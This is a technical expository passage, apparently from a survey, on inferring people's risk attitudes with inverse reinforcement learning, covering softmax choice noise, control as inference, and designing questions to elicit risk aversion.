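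They tested this on simulated agents moving around a grid. Some squares end the journey with a reward of +1 or −1, others cost 0.1, and the rest pay 0.1. An agent moves in the direction it chose 93% of the time. The agents ranged from risk-seeking to strongly averse to losses, and each supplied 1,000 trajectories. The likelihood can have several peaks, so Ratliff and Mazumdar ran the search from five random starting points and kept the best result. With the shifted curve, the fitted action probabilities differed from the true ones by only 0.010 to 0.013 on average. (The measure is half the sum of the absolute differences, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.)

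People's true curves will rarely belong to the family an analyst picks, so a test with the wrong family is more realistic. Ratliff and Mazumdar simulated an agent with a prospect-theory curve and fitted an exponential one, which bends the same way everywhere and so can't be concave for gains and convex for losses. The error was 0.054, compared with 0.015 for the right family. The fitted agent still had the same most likely path as the true agent, so predicting that path correctly is weak evidence that the curve is right.

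Their second example combines real price data with simulated riders. A rider in Washington, D.C., sees the current surge multiplier, which raises the fare when demand is high, and either takes a car or waits for the price to fall. Waiting has a cost, and a rider who waits until the last period must take a car at the price then. Ratliff and Mazumdar used data recorded every three minutes in November 2016 to estimate how the multiplier changes, and took travel times from Uber. The multiplier stays the same over the next three minutes with probability 0.876 at the normal price and 0.552 at the highest level. For simulated riders with prospect-theory curves, the average error was between 0.006 and 0.013. Riders who were more averse to losses were more likely to take a car at once. The preprint is inconsistent about whether this was also true of more risk-averse riders.

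The journal version of *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2019) leaves out the ride-sharing example and lists estimating the reference point as an open question. The experiments in both versions set the reference point to zero and β to 4, and the analyst knew both values. With people, the analyst would know neither, and either a low β or a flat curve can make choices look insensitive to large losses.

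### One curve for the whole return

A curve for single steps leaves out the effect of past earnings, so Lazzati and Metelli apply the curve to the total instead. Their agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)]

over H steps, where each reward is between 0 and 1. U is continuous and strictly increasing, with U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H to fix its scale. The analyst knows the rewards and looks for U. (Recovering both at once is harder; see "Telling costs, risk aversion and mistakes apart".)

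Choices without risk reveal nothing about U in this model. If every action has a certain outcome, the agent picks the sequence with the highest total, and every increasing U ranks totals in the same order. A courier with any such U would choose a sure 30 minutes over a sure 40.

This result depends on the agent never making mistakes. If the courier chose by softmax over the values of U, the analyst could infer the difference between U at 30 minutes and U at 40 from the share of days on the slower route, even without a gamble. The analyst would then be inferring risk aversion from how often the courier errs, which is reliable only if the same curve determines both ("How choice noise distorts estimates of risk aversion").

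### What one environment leaves open

When outcomes are risky, a choice does constrain U, but often only loosely. In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, the agent takes the first of two actions.

| Action | Chance of a total of 1 | Chance of 1.5 | Chance of 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (chosen) | 40% | 50% | 10% | 1.35 |
| Second | 20% | 80% | 0% | 1.40 |

The choice is optimal if 0.1U(2) + 0.5U(1.5) + 0.4U(1) is at least 0.8U(1.5) + 0.2U(1). Since U(2) = 2, this simplifies to

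U(1.5) ≤ ⅔ × (1 + U(1))

A risk-neutral agent would have U(1) = 1 and U(1.5) = 1.5, which violates the inequality, so this agent is not risk-neutral. The inequality also implies that U(1.5) is less than halfway between U(1) and U(2), which means the agent is risk-seeking over totals between 1 and 2. But it barely constrains the agent's attitude to risk over totals below 1. One curve that satisfies it has U(1) = 0.5 and U(1.5) = 0.9, and another has U(1) = 1.5 and U(1.5) = 1.6. An agent choosing between a sure total of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2 would take the gamble under the first curve and refuse it under the second, because the gamble's expected utility is 1 under both.

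Lazzati and Metelli prove that predictions can fail in this way when only the transition probabilities change, or only the rewards. Using the inferred curve to act on someone's behalf can fail even in the original environment. Suppose an agent takes a sure total of 0.5 and declines a 9% chance of 1. One compatible curve has U(0.5) = 0.1 and U(1) = 1.11, which makes the two options equally good, so a program that maximises it could take the gamble. If the agent's real curve has U(0.5) = 1.099 and U(1) = 1.1, the gamble is worth only 0.099 to the agent, 91% less than the sure total. Lazzati and Metelli point out that copying the observed behaviour would be safer for this purpose.

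These constructed cases show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. An analyst can avoid much of the ambiguity by assuming a family of curves. Under CARA, for example, the courier's choice of the 40-minute route implies that κ is at least about 0.014 per minute, which constrains predictions about every other gamble. Those predictions depend as much on the assumed family as on the courier's choice, and they fail if the family is wrong.

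### Enough gambles to trace the curve

Observing the agent in more environments shrinks the set of compatible utilities, as it does for rewards. Lazzati and Metelli prove that only one U remains if the analyst sees every optimal deterministic policy for every possible combination of transitions and rewards. The proof adapts a standard method from economics, in which the agent chooses between a guaranteed total reward and a gamble between a higher and a lower total. The analyst varies the odds until both choices are optimal, which means the utility of the guaranteed total equals the expected utility of the gamble.

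An example with two steps, where U(2) = 2, shows how this works. Suppose we find the following points of indifference.

| Sure total | Gamble | Chance of the higher total at indifference | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 or 1 | 2/3 | U(1.5) = ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × U(1) |
| 1 | 1.5 or 0.5 | 3/5 | U(1) = ⅗ × U(1.5) + ⅖ × U(0.5) |
| 0.5 | 1 or 0 | 4/7 | U(0.5) = 4/7 × U(1) |

Solving the three equations gives U(0.5) = 0.8, U(1) = 1.4 and U(1.5) = 1.8. Each additional half unit adds less utility than the one before, so this agent is risk averse. A risk-neutral agent would be indifferent at even odds in all three cases. Once U(1) is known, one further gamble determines U at any other total.

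A single decision in this model can't offer a gamble between 0 and 2, although asking about one directly would be simpler. Each step gives a reward of at most 1, so a total of 2 requires a reward of 1 at the first step. The agent receives that reward before chance decides the outcome, so the losing branch includes it too.

The theorem assumes that the analyst can set the odds freely and can tell when the agent is exactly indifferent, conditions closer to an interview than to observing everyday behaviour. It also requires the agent to choose without error, because a person who answers inconsistently near the point of indifference gives a range of odds instead of a single value.

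### Testing a curve and searching for one

With a finite record, Lazzati and Metelli no longer require the behaviour to be exactly optimal. They measure how far it falls short of optimal under a candidate U, as Lazzati and colleagues did for rewards, and add up the shortfalls over all the environments.

The first algorithm, CATY-UL, tests a curve that the analyst supplies:

1. Sample every action in every state equally often to estimate the transition probabilities.
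2. Calculate the total reward of each recorded trajectory, and average U over these totals.
3. Compute the highest average U that any policy could achieve, using the enlarged state that includes the reward collected so far.
4. Subtract the second result from the third, sum over environments, and accept the curve if the sum is at most a chosen threshold Δ.

In the two-action example, the linear utility function U(x) = x gives the recorded behaviour a value of 1.35 and the best policy a value of 1.40. The shortfall is 0.05. The algorithm therefore rejects risk neutrality at Δ = 0.01 but accepts it at Δ = 0.1, so a large Δ can hide the agent's attitude to risk.

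The algorithm rounds rewards to a grid to keep the enlarged state manageable, which is accurate enough if U is not too steep. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with enough data, there is a high probability that the test is right about every curve whose shortfall differs from Δ by more than ε. Halving ε requires about four times as many demonstrations for a single candidate, and about sixteen times as many for a guarantee that covers all candidates at once.

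The second algorithm, TRACTOR-UL, searches for a compatible curve. It starts from any U, computes the best policy for it, and compares how often that policy and the agent reach each total. The update is

new U(x) = old U(x) − step size × (policy's frequency of x − agent's frequency of x)

This update resembles the one in maximum-entropy IRL, but uses the frequency of each total instead of the feature counts. After each update, the algorithm moves to the nearest curve that is increasing, has the right end points and is not too steep. It returns the average of all the curves it has tried.

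The search starts again from the straight line. The best policy takes the second action, so it reaches 1.5 on 80% of occasions, while the agent does so on only 50%. With a step size of 0.2, U(1.5) falls from 1.5 to 1.44. U(1) rises from 1 to 1.04 because the agent reaches 1 more often than the policy does. After another round, U(1.5) is 1.38 and U(1) is 1.08. These values satisfy the inequality, so the best policy now takes the first action, as the agent does, and the updates stop. The search has found a compatible curve near its starting point, but that curve may be far from the agent's own. When Lazzati and Metelli ran the algorithm on one person's answers, different starting curves produced results with much the same shape but in different places.

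The algorithm converged fastest on those answers with a step size of 100, which would normally be far too large. Lazzati and Metelli attribute this partly to the large number of compatible curves, which made small steps unnecessary. In simulations with several environments, fewer curves were compatible and the best step size could be much smaller.

### Fifteen people and a five-step game

Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of a laboratory how they would play a game with five steps and four levels. Players start at the second level, Medium. At each step they can stay at their level and collect its payment, collect double that payment with a one-in-five chance of dropping a level, or collect nothing for a one-in-three chance of moving up. The payment for staying is €0 at the lowest level, €30 at Medium, and €100 and €500 at the two levels above. Participants knew all the odds and said what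 they would do in 33 combinations of level, step and money earned so far.

Ten of the 15 gave answers that depended on past earnings. A player at Medium with two steps left illustrates why someone might do this. The player will collect the double payment at the last step because they have nothing to lose by doing so.

| Action now | Further earnings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | €90 for certain | €90 |
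| Collect double | €120 (80%) or €60 (20%) | €108 |
| Try to move up | €200 (33%) or €60 (67%) | €107 |

A risk-neutral player chooses to collect double no matter how much they have already earned. A player with CRRA utility and ω = 5 who has earned nothing values that option the same as a certain €85, which is less than the €90 from staying, so they stay. If the same player has already earned €300, they value the final total from collecting double the same as a certain €404, which is more than the €390 they would have by staying, so they collect double.

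Ten out of 15 is evidence against models in which only the level and the step matter, including Ratliff and Mazumdar's if the state leaves out earnings. But it supports Lazzati and Metelli's model less directly. Collecting double and trying to move up differ by little more than €1 on average, so a risk-neutral participant could easily choose one at €60 and the other at €90 for reasons unrelated to the extra €30, and this would still be counted as dependence on earnings. Asking the same questions twice would show how much of the variation is inconsistency. People might also judge risks relative to a reference point that moves with their recent results, which a fixed curve over total earnings can't represent.

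The answers were also hypothetical and came from people with enough technical background to understand the model. For amounts they had not asked about, Lazzati and Metelli used the nearest answer, and they assumed that everyone would act sensibly at the lowest level and at the last step. The study makes it plausible that past earnings matter, but showing that one utility curve explains how they matter would require repeated choices with real money.

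### When the rewards themselves are random

Both models assume the analyst already knows the reward function. Distributional IRL, developed by Wu and colleagues, instead infers a distribution of rewards for each state and action. The motivation comes partly from neuroscience. Dopamine is a reward-related signal that shapes what animals do, and it varies considerably between trials, so a single number per action may describe an animal's rewards poorly.

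Matching average returns, as maximum-entropy IRL does, cannot recover such a distribution, because different distributions can have the same average. Wu and colleagues therefore compare entire distributions of returns, using *first-order stochastic dominance*. Route A dominates route B if the courier is at least as likely to meet any given time limit on A as on B. Anyone with an increasing utility function then likes A at least as much as B, so the comparison does not require knowing U. Neither of the courier's two routes dominates the other, because the second is more likely to take under 40 minutes but also more likely to take over 40.

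The method alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the reward distributions to reduce how far the learned policy's returns exceed the expert's at each percentile, with a penalty for deviating from a prior. The second improves the policy according to a chosen risk measure plus an entropy bonus. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed to reach an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε².

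They tested the method on synthetic problems, recordings of animal behaviour and brain activity, and simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They report that it recovered meaningful reward distributions and controlled the robots better than earlier methods that learn only from fixed recordings. Success with the robots shows that the learned policies are good, but not that the reward distributions are right. The animal data include no independent record of the true distribution to compare with.

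A risk measure that doesn't match the expert's can distort the inferred rewards. Suppose the expert is a risk-neutral courier who always takes the second route. Under the true costs, a learner that uses CVaR with α = 0.05 treats that route as a 70-minute trip and takes the first. Its returns are then 30 minutes better than the expert's in the worst fifth of cases, an average excess of 6 minutes. The method tries to remove this excess by changing the rewards. Leaving the prior and the entropy bonus aside, the learner will take the second route only if the new rewards make a delayed trip no worse than a 40-minute one, or the first route at least as bad as a 70-minute one. The risk-neutral courier would then look like one who hardly minds delays.

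## How choice noise distorts estimates of risk aversion

Lazzati and Metelli assume an agent who never makes mistakes. To allow for mistakes, analysts usually apply a softmax policy to the expected utility of each option. This combination can imply that a more risk-averse person takes more risks, even though the softmax policy and expected utility are each reasonable on their own.

### When more risk aversion means more gambling

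Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, consider a choice between a sure $5 and a gamble that pays $1 with probability 0.9 and $60 with probability 0.1. Suppose the person has CRRA utility and follows a softmax policy with β = 1. If the person is risk-neutral (ω = 0), the gamble is worth its average of $6.90, so the utility difference is 1.90 and the person takes the gamble with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.90)), or 87%.

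| Risk aversion ω | Gamble's certainty equivalent | Utility of gamble minus utility of $5 | Chance of taking the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.90 | 1.90 | 87% |
| 0.26 | $4.35 | −0.43 | 39% |
| 0.75 | $1.93 | −1.27 | 22% |
| 3 | $1.05 | −0.43 | 39% |
| 10 | $1.01 | −0.10 | 48% |

The certainty equivalent falls throughout the table, but the chance of taking the gamble falls only until ω is about 0.75 and then rises. Someone with ω = 10 finds the gamble barely better than a sure $1, yet the model predicts they will choose the gamble over a sure $5 almost half the time.

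CRRA utilities bunch together as ω grows. At ω = 3, $1 has a utility of −0.5, $5 has a utility of −0.02, and no amount of money has a utility above 0. At ω = 10, every amount from $1 upwards lies between −0.11 and 0. The random shocks stay the same size, so they outweigh differences that matter a great deal to the person.

This also happens with other gambles and with choice rules other than softmax. In any random utility model with independent shocks from one distribution, the chance of taking the gamble rises and falls with the utility difference. Here the difference is zero at an ω of about 0.19, where the person is indifferent. It then becomes negative but approaches zero again as ω grows without limit, so at some point it must rise, and the chance of taking the gamble rises with it. The turning point is the same for every β. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that, for amounts of at least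 1, this happens under both CRRA and CARA for every pair of gambles in which people with low risk aversion prefer one and people with high risk aversion prefer the other.

### A scale that changes with the curve

As with costs, β has meaning only relative to the scale of the utilities. That scale changes with ω, so a fixed β means something different for each ω.

Writing the amounts in cents multiplies every CRRA utility by 100^(1 − ω), which is about 3.2 at ω = 0.75 but only 0.0001 at ω = 3. With β still at 1, the chance that someone with ω = 3 takes the gamble rises from 39% to 50%, although nobody's money or preferences have changed. The turning point drops from 0.75 to about 0.34. Raising the stakes a hundredfold has the same effect, and Apesteguia and Ballester prove that as the stakes grow, the turning point approaches 0.19, the ω at which a person is indifferent.

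Under CARA, it also matters where the analyst sets zero when measuring returns. Suppose a courier has κ = 0.02 and β = 1, and chooses between a risky route that takes 30 or 70 minutes and a route that always takes 40. For this courier, the risky route is as bad as a certain 41 minutes. If the analyst measures the return as minus the minutes spent, the model predicts that the courier takes the risky route on 10% of days. If the analyst measures it as the minutes left out of 90, the model predicts 41%. For a more cautious courier with κ = 0.1, the predictions are practically zero and 44%. Adding 90 to every outcome doesn't change a CARA courier's preferences, so an analyst who infers κ from how often the courier takes the risky route gets an estimate that depends on which measure they use.

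### Two estimates or a ceiling

If someone takes the $60 gamble 39 times in 100, an analyst who fixes β at 1 can fit the record equally well with ω = 0.26 or ω = 3. A person with ω = 0.26 would give up the gamble for $4.35, while a person with ω = 3 would give it up for $1.05. Repeating the same choice would not help the analyst tell which value is right, because both predict the same frequency.

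If someone takes the gamble only 5 times in 100, no value of ω fits, because the lowest frequency the model can produce is 22%. Maximum likelihood then returns the closest-fitting value, 0.75, however risk averse the person is, so the people whose choices show the most risk aversion can't receive a high estimate.

Offering different gambles helps in estimating risk aversion because their turning points differ. Letting β vary also helps, but only if the gambles are varied enough to distinguish the effect of a steep utility curve from that of low choice noise.

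### What this did to estimates for 253 Danes

Apesteguia and Ballester reanalysed an experiment that Steffen Andersen and colleagues published in 2008. A representative sample of 253 Danish adults made 7,928 choices from 40 pairs of gambles, with prizes of 50 to 4,500 kroner. In a typical pair, one gamble paid 4,500 or 50 kroner and the other paid 2,500 or 1,000, with the same odds. For pairs with even odds, the turning points lie between 0.29 and 0.61, well within the range of ordinary estimates.

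They fitted a random utility model with softmax choice and a random parameter model, which puts the shock on ω itself. Both models included a small chance of picking the wrong option by accident.

| Group | Noise on utilities: ω | Noise on ω: ω | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 people | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Most risk-averse half | 1.03 | 1.23 | 0.15 to 0.26 |
| Most risk-averse fifth | 1.46 | 1.87 | 0.23 to 0.61 |

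The gap widens with risk aversion, as the theory predicts. In the random utility model, β also rises, from 0.275 for the whole sample to 128.8 for the most risk-averse fifth, a factor of almost 470, though the second figure is very imprecise. Nearly all of this rise could simply offset a change in the scale of utility, because at 2,000 kroner, raising ω from 0.66 to 1.46 reduces the utility of one more krone by a factor of about 450. This seems more plausible than the most cautious people being hundreds of times more careful. When Apesteguia and Ballester held β at its value for the whole sample, the estimate of ω for the most risk-averse fifth fell to 0.71, compared with 1.92 in the random parameter model.

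They call the gap a bias, which assumes that the random parameter model is closer to the truth. The intervals show that the two models' estimates differ for these people, but nobody knows the people's true ω. Keffert and Schweizer fitted five models to the same pooled data and got estimates from 0.66 to 0.87. Two of the models that avoid the reversal on these gambles gave 0.75 and 0.87, a wider gap than the one between the random parameter model and softmax.

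Estimates of how people discount later payments can show the same reversal, but mainly when both payments are far in the future. In the Danish data, the two models gave nearly identical annual discount rates of 27% and 26%.

### Moving the noise

In the random parameter model, a person's risk aversion varies from one choice to the next, and each time the person picks the option that is best for that day's value. With a logistic shock of precision λ, the chance of taking the $60 gamble is

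1 / (1 + exp(λ(ω − 0.19)))

where 0.19 is the level of indifference. This always falls as ω rises, because a higher ω leaves fewer shocks that could bring the person below 0.19.

Under the model, nobody should ever choose an option that is worse at every level of risk aversion. People sometimes do, so the analyst has to add accidental errors. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle, 2021) explains such choices differently. Households differ in risk aversion, and each picks the best of the insurance policies it happens to consider. Because only the ranking of the policies matters, the reversal does not arise. Applied to deductibles for car and home insurance, this limited-consideration model fitted better than a softmax model in which risk aversion varies between households. It implied that households are strongly risk averse on average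 but consider low coverage more often than high coverage. An analyst who assumed that everyone looks at every policy could mistake some of that inattention for risk tolerance.

Another remedy keeps the shocks on the options but measures the options in money, by their certainty equivalents. This works when one option is a sure amount, because the gamble's certainty equivalent falls steadily as ω rises. Under CARA it also works for all gambles if we adopt the weaker requirement that Keffert and Schweizer propose, described below. Under CRRA it can fail when both options are risky. Suppose one gamble offers even chances of 4,500 or 50 kroner, and a safer one offers even chances of 2,500 or 1,000. The safer gamble's certainty equivalent is higher by about 1,344 kroner at ω = 1.67, but by only 1,242 at ω = 3. Keffert and Schweizer found such reversals in 36 of the 40 Danish pairs, and the other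 four involve no risk. One participant's answers to three of the four sets of questions implied ω above 1.16, and the answers to the remaining set implied ω between 0.15 and 0.65. With noise on certainty equivalents, the best-fitting ω for this person was 3.23, higher than any of the answers required.

A third possibility is to keep the noise on utilities but estimate β separately for each person. Keffert and Schweizer tried this with all five models. Making everyone share the same noise parameters squeezed nearly all the softmax estimates into the range from −1 to 1. For 164 of the 253 people, the softmax estimate with shared noise differed by more than 0.2 from the one with individual noise. Sharing the parameters made much less difference in the other four models. With individual noise, softmax agreed well with the other models over the range of ω that the questions could identify.

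This is reassuring for anyone who has already fitted softmax models person by person, but each participant had answered at least 24 questions about varied gambles. A person's everyday behaviour may include only one or two kinds of risky choice, and with a single pair of options the reversal remains at every β.

### How much consistency to demand

Keffert and Schweizer agree that softmax over expected utility is risky to use, but they think that Apesteguia and Ballester set too strict a standard for the alternatives. Suppose two gambles both pay 4 with probability one third. Otherwise, the safer gamble pays 10, and the riskier one pays 9 or 12 with equal probability. Under CRRA, people prefer the riskier gamble if their ω is below 4.91 and the safer one if it is above. But someone with an extremely high ω cares almost only about the worst outcome, which is 4 in both cases, so they are nearly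 indifferent between the gambles.

The preference for the safer gamble is therefore strongest at a moderate level of risk aversion, ω = 6. If people make more mistakes when less is at stake for them, the most risk-averse people should choose the safer gamble less reliably than people with ω = 6. The problem is the use of these two gambles to measure risk aversion, not an inconsistency in the model that predicts this.

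Keffert and Schweizer measure the strength of a preference by a risk premium π, the amount that, added to every outcome of the worse option, would make it as good as the better one. They count π as positive when the safer option is better. They require the probability of choosing the safer option to rise with ω only for pairs where π rises with ω. This still covers every choice between a gamble and a sure amount and, under CARA and CRRA, pairs of two-outcome gambles with matching odds, such as the Danish ones. They then build a model that meets the requirement by setting the probability of choosing the safer option to 1/(1 + exp(−βπ)).

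For the $60 gamble, the premium is −$1.90 at ω = 0, $2.31 at ω = 0.75 and $3.74 at ω = 3. The table compares the four places to put the noise, with β = 1 for the first three and λ = 3 for the last.

| ω | Noise on utilities | Noise on certainty equivalents | Noise on the risk premium | Noise on ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 87% | 87% | 64% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 4% | 9% | 16% |
| 3 | 39% | 2% | 2% | 0.02% |

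Only the first column reverses. The last column differs from the others because the random parameter model ignores how strong a preference is, which can also lead to odd predictions. In another of Keffert and Schweizer's examples, a very risk-averse person almost always takes the safer of two gambles. If the riskier gamble's worst outcome is raised to 0.01 above the safer gamble's, the same person almost always takes the riskier one.

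The data do not show which model is best. With noise estimated for each person, the premium model fitted best for 104 people, the random parameter model for 102 and softmax over utilities for 99, with ties counted for every model involved. Keffert and Schweizer suggest choosing by the kind of mistake people make. Noise on ω suits people who are unsure of their preferences, while noise on certainty equivalents suits people who convert each option into money and make small errors in doing so.

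### Models that count on good luck

Choice noise can also introduce a taste for risk where the analyst never meant to model one. This happens in *control as inference*, an approach that treats planning as a problem in statistics. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the construction. Let an agent act at random, and label each step "optimal" with a probability proportional to exp(βr), where r is the reward. Keep only the trajectories in which every step has the label, and count how often each action appears in them. If actions have certain outcomes, these frequencies are exactly the softmax policy from the soft Bellman equations. If outcomes are random, the action values are instead

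Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1/β) log E[exp(βV(s′))]

The ordinary soft Bellman equation uses the plain average E[V(s′)] instead of the last term. The logarithm of the average exponential is never smaller than the plain average, and it gives most weight to the best outcomes. Selecting trajectories by reward keeps those that were lucky as well as those with good choices.

Take the risk-neutral courier with β = 0.5 and the route that takes 30 minutes with probability 0.8 and 70 otherwise. The new formula values this route at

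2 × log(0.8 × e^(−15) + 0.2 × e^(−35)) = −30.4

so a route that averages 38 minutes counts as one of 30.4. Among the selected trips by this route, only about one in two billion has a delay. As Levine puts the problem, the agent assumes that it has some control over chance. The predicted share of the 40-minute route falls from 27% to 0.8%.

The formula is also the certainty equivalent of a CARA agent with κ = −β, which is a risk-seeking agent. Raising β therefore makes the agent's choices less noisy and also makes it seek more risk. At β = 0.05, the same route counts as 33.8 minutes. As β grows, the figure approaches 30, and the agent ignores the delay.

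An analyst who fits costs with this formula will misread ordinary behaviour. Suppose the courier takes the 40-minute route on 27 days in 100. The model values that route at 30.4 minutes, so with β fixed at 0.5, it can fit the courier's choices only by adding a hidden cost of about 7.6 minutes. The courier would seem to hate the cobbles, but in fact minds delays only as much as anyone who cares about the average travel time.

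Maximising the entropy of whole trajectories, which Gleave and Toyer warn against, causes a milder error. At β = 0.5, the bonus for an unpredictable outcome on the courier's risky route is worth 1.0 minute, and it would still be worth 1.0 minute if the delay lasted three hours.

Levine's remedy is to keep the transition probabilities at their true values and look for the policy whose trajectories come closest to the selected ones. The transition probabilities then appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel, leaving the agent's objective with an entropy bonus. This brings back the plain average, so the risky route counts as 38 minutes again and no hidden cost is needed to explain the 27% share.

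Ziebart and colleagues had already derived the same equations using causal entropy, the subject of Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). Their 2008 approximation had the same fault because it weighted future states by the exponential of their reward.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the optimism an artefact of exact inference. It may sometimes be wanted, since some people do seek risk. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) places the selected-trajectory policy at the risk-seeking limit of a family of policies with different attitudes to risk, so an analyst could choose or estimate the attitude instead of accepting the one built into the method. When every action has only one possible outcome, the optimistic formula and the plain average give identical values,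 so an analyst who tests a method only on road maps with fixed travel times will not notice which of the two it uses.

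## Telling costs, risk aversion and mistakes apart

To find out why the courier takes the 40-minute route, a dispatcher can measure how often the courier takes it when the second route's travel time changes.

Let c be the hidden cost of the second route in minutes. Let m be the certainty equivalent of its travel time, which depends on the courier's risk aversion κ under CARA utility. We apply the softmax noise to minutes because noise on utilities distorts estimates of risk aversion. The log odds of taking the first route are then β(m + c − 40). Suppose the city retimes its traffic lights twice, and the dispatcher records the courier's choices under each timetable.

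| Second route's travel time | Days on the 40-minute route | Log odds | What they imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 minutes for certain | 37.8% | −0.5 | β(c − 2) = −0.5 |
| 35 minutes for certain | 11.9% | −2 | β(c − 5) = −2 |
| 30 minutes (80%) or 70 (20%) | 62.2% | 0.5 | β(m + c − 40) = 0.5 |

Risk aversion doesn't affect the two certain timetables, so we can use them to find β and c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 3β = 1.5, so β = 0.5, and the first equation then gives c = 1. Putting both values into the last equation gives m = 40, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.014 per minute.

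Without the certain timetables, the dispatcher would have only the 62.2%, which fits many combinations.

| β | c | κ | What the courier would be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.014 | Minds the cobbles a little and is slightly risk averse |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 | Minds the cobbles and is risk-neutral |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | Does not mind the cobbles and is risk averse |
| 0.05 | 12 | 0 | Hates the cobbles and chooses very carelessly |
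| 0.034 | 0 | 0.1 | Is very risk averse and chooses very carelessly |

Softmax errors alone can't explain the 62.2%, because if c and κ were both zero, the courier would take the first route on fewer than half of the days at any positive β.

Estimating all three numbers takes a lot of data. With 100 days under each timetable, the standard error is about 0.12 for β, 0.6 minutes for c and 0.9 minutes for m. A 95% interval for κ then runs from roughly 0.002 to 0.025, so the dispatcher could be fairly sure that the courier is risk averse but could not tell whether the aversion is negligible or substantial.

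### Four ways to get the wrong answer

The calculation assumes that β is the same under all three timetables. If the courier pays more attention when more is at stake, β might be 0.25 when the second route takes 38 minutes and 0.4 when it takes 35. A courier with no dislike of cobbles would then choose the routes with exactly the first two frequencies. If β is also 0.25 for the gamble, m is 42 and κ is about 0.026. The dispatcher would have inferred a dislike of cobbles that doesn't exist and underestimated the courier's risk aversion by about half.

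Looking for even splits is safer, because an indifferent courier splits the days evenly at any β. If c is 1, the split is even when the second route always takes 39 minutes. If c is 0, the split is even when that route always takes 40. The dispatcher can then restore the gamble and vary the *first* route's time until the split is even again, which happens when that time is m + c.

A habit of taking the first route adds a fixed amount to its log odds, and so does the hidden cost, so even splits don't distinguish the two. If the habit adds 0.5, a courier with β = 0.5 behaves under every timetable as if c were 1. Paving the cobbles would distinguish them, because it would remove the hidden cost but not the habit.

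False beliefs are another problem, because a risk-neutral courier who puts the chance of a delay at 25% also has an m of 40. Suppose the second route now takes 30 or 110 minutes, with the same odds as before, and the first takes 50. The CARA courier takes the first route on about 95% of days, and the misinformed courier takes it on 62%. A courier who minimises CVaR with α = 0.8 also takes it on 62% of days. To tell these last two apart, the dispatcher has to state the true odds, as Liu, Liu and Wei do in their questions about risk.

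The last problem arises when the dispatcher doesn't know how bad each travel time is for the courier. On single-leg trips, a risk-neutral courier for whom t minutes cost exp(κt) makes the same choices as a CARA courier who minds every minute equally. The dispatcher can tell them apart only from trips with several legs. Suppose each of two legs has an even chance of taking 30 or 70 minutes. On one itinerary exactly one leg runs late, so the total is always 100 minutes. On another, both legs run late or neither does, so the total is 60 or 140. The risk-neutral courier adds up the cost of each leg and is indifferent between the itineraries. The CARA courier cares about the total time and, with κ = 0.014, finds the second itinerary as bad as a certain 111 minutes, so prefers the first.

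### Designing the questions

An analyst who can choose the environment doesn't have to wait for it to change. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) studies how to choose environments that reveal an agent's costs and risk measure together. Its risk measures are weighted averages of CVaR at different levels. These measures change the weight given to probabilities, whereas a cost function changes the weight given to outcomes, so an analyst can separate the two even from single decisions.

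Two couriers face trips of 30, 40 or 70 minutes. The first is risk-neutral and assigns these trips costs of 0, 0.125 and 1. The second minimises CVaR with α = 0.5 and assigns costs of 0, 0.25 and 1. Each chooses between a certain 40-minute trip and a gamble that takes 70 minutes with probability q and 30 otherwise. Both prefer the certain trip if q is above 0.125 and the gamble if it is below, so their choices don't show which courier is risk-averse, whatever the value of q.

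If an even chance of 30 or 40 minutes replaces the certain trip and q is 0.1, the two couriers choose differently. The risk-neutral courier takes the new trip because its average cost is 0.0625, compared with 0.1 for the gamble. The other courier takes the gamble because its worst half of outcomes costs 0.2, compared with 0.25 for the new trip.

Cheng and colleagues prove that such a question exists for any two different combinations of costs and risk measure. In the environment they construct, no action is optimal for both. A second theorem extends this to endless sequences of decisions by agents who apply the risk measure at every step. In that setting, the environments can also distinguish between two discount factors. The theorems require that every state has a different cost, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the risk measure does not put unlimited weight on the worst outcomes.

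There must also be at least three states. If every trip took either 30 or 70 minutes, every courier who prefers short trips would choose the option with the lower chance of taking 70, however risk averse they were.

To get from pairs to a full answer, the analyst starts with a finite list of candidates that includes the true one. After each answer, every candidate receives a weight proportional to

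exp(−k × total regret)

where regret is how much worse the agent's choices are than the best available ones, judged by that candidate's costs and risk measure. The true candidate never has any regret, because Cheng and colleagues assume the agent always chooses optimally. They prove that, even if the analyst picks environments at random, the weight on the true candidate almost surely approaches 1.

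Random questions are slow, though. In a simulation with single decisions, three states and 36 candidates, they took up to 5,000 rounds. Cheng and colleagues did much better by choosing, from 500 environments, the one where the leading candidates would most regret each other's choices. Sequences of decisions took longer because the analyst also had to learn the discount factor. Cheng and colleagues have automated financial advisers in mind but acknowledge that no client will answer hundreds of questions. Raising k speeds this up but can make the analyst confident in the wrong candidate.

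The finite list creates a similar danger. When the list omitted the true risk measure, well-chosen questions eventually led to the closest candidate, and the final weights did not show that the list was incomplete. Random questions never led to a clear answer.

The method also has no model of noisy choice yet. Cheng and colleagues leave that to later work, and they didn't test the method on an agent that makes mistakes. A wrong answer doesn't eliminate the true candidate, though, which is an advantage over methods that rule candidates out for good. With k = 4, for example, a mistake with a loss of 0.1 multiplies the true candidate's unnormalised weight by 0.67.

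### Investors with more than one motive

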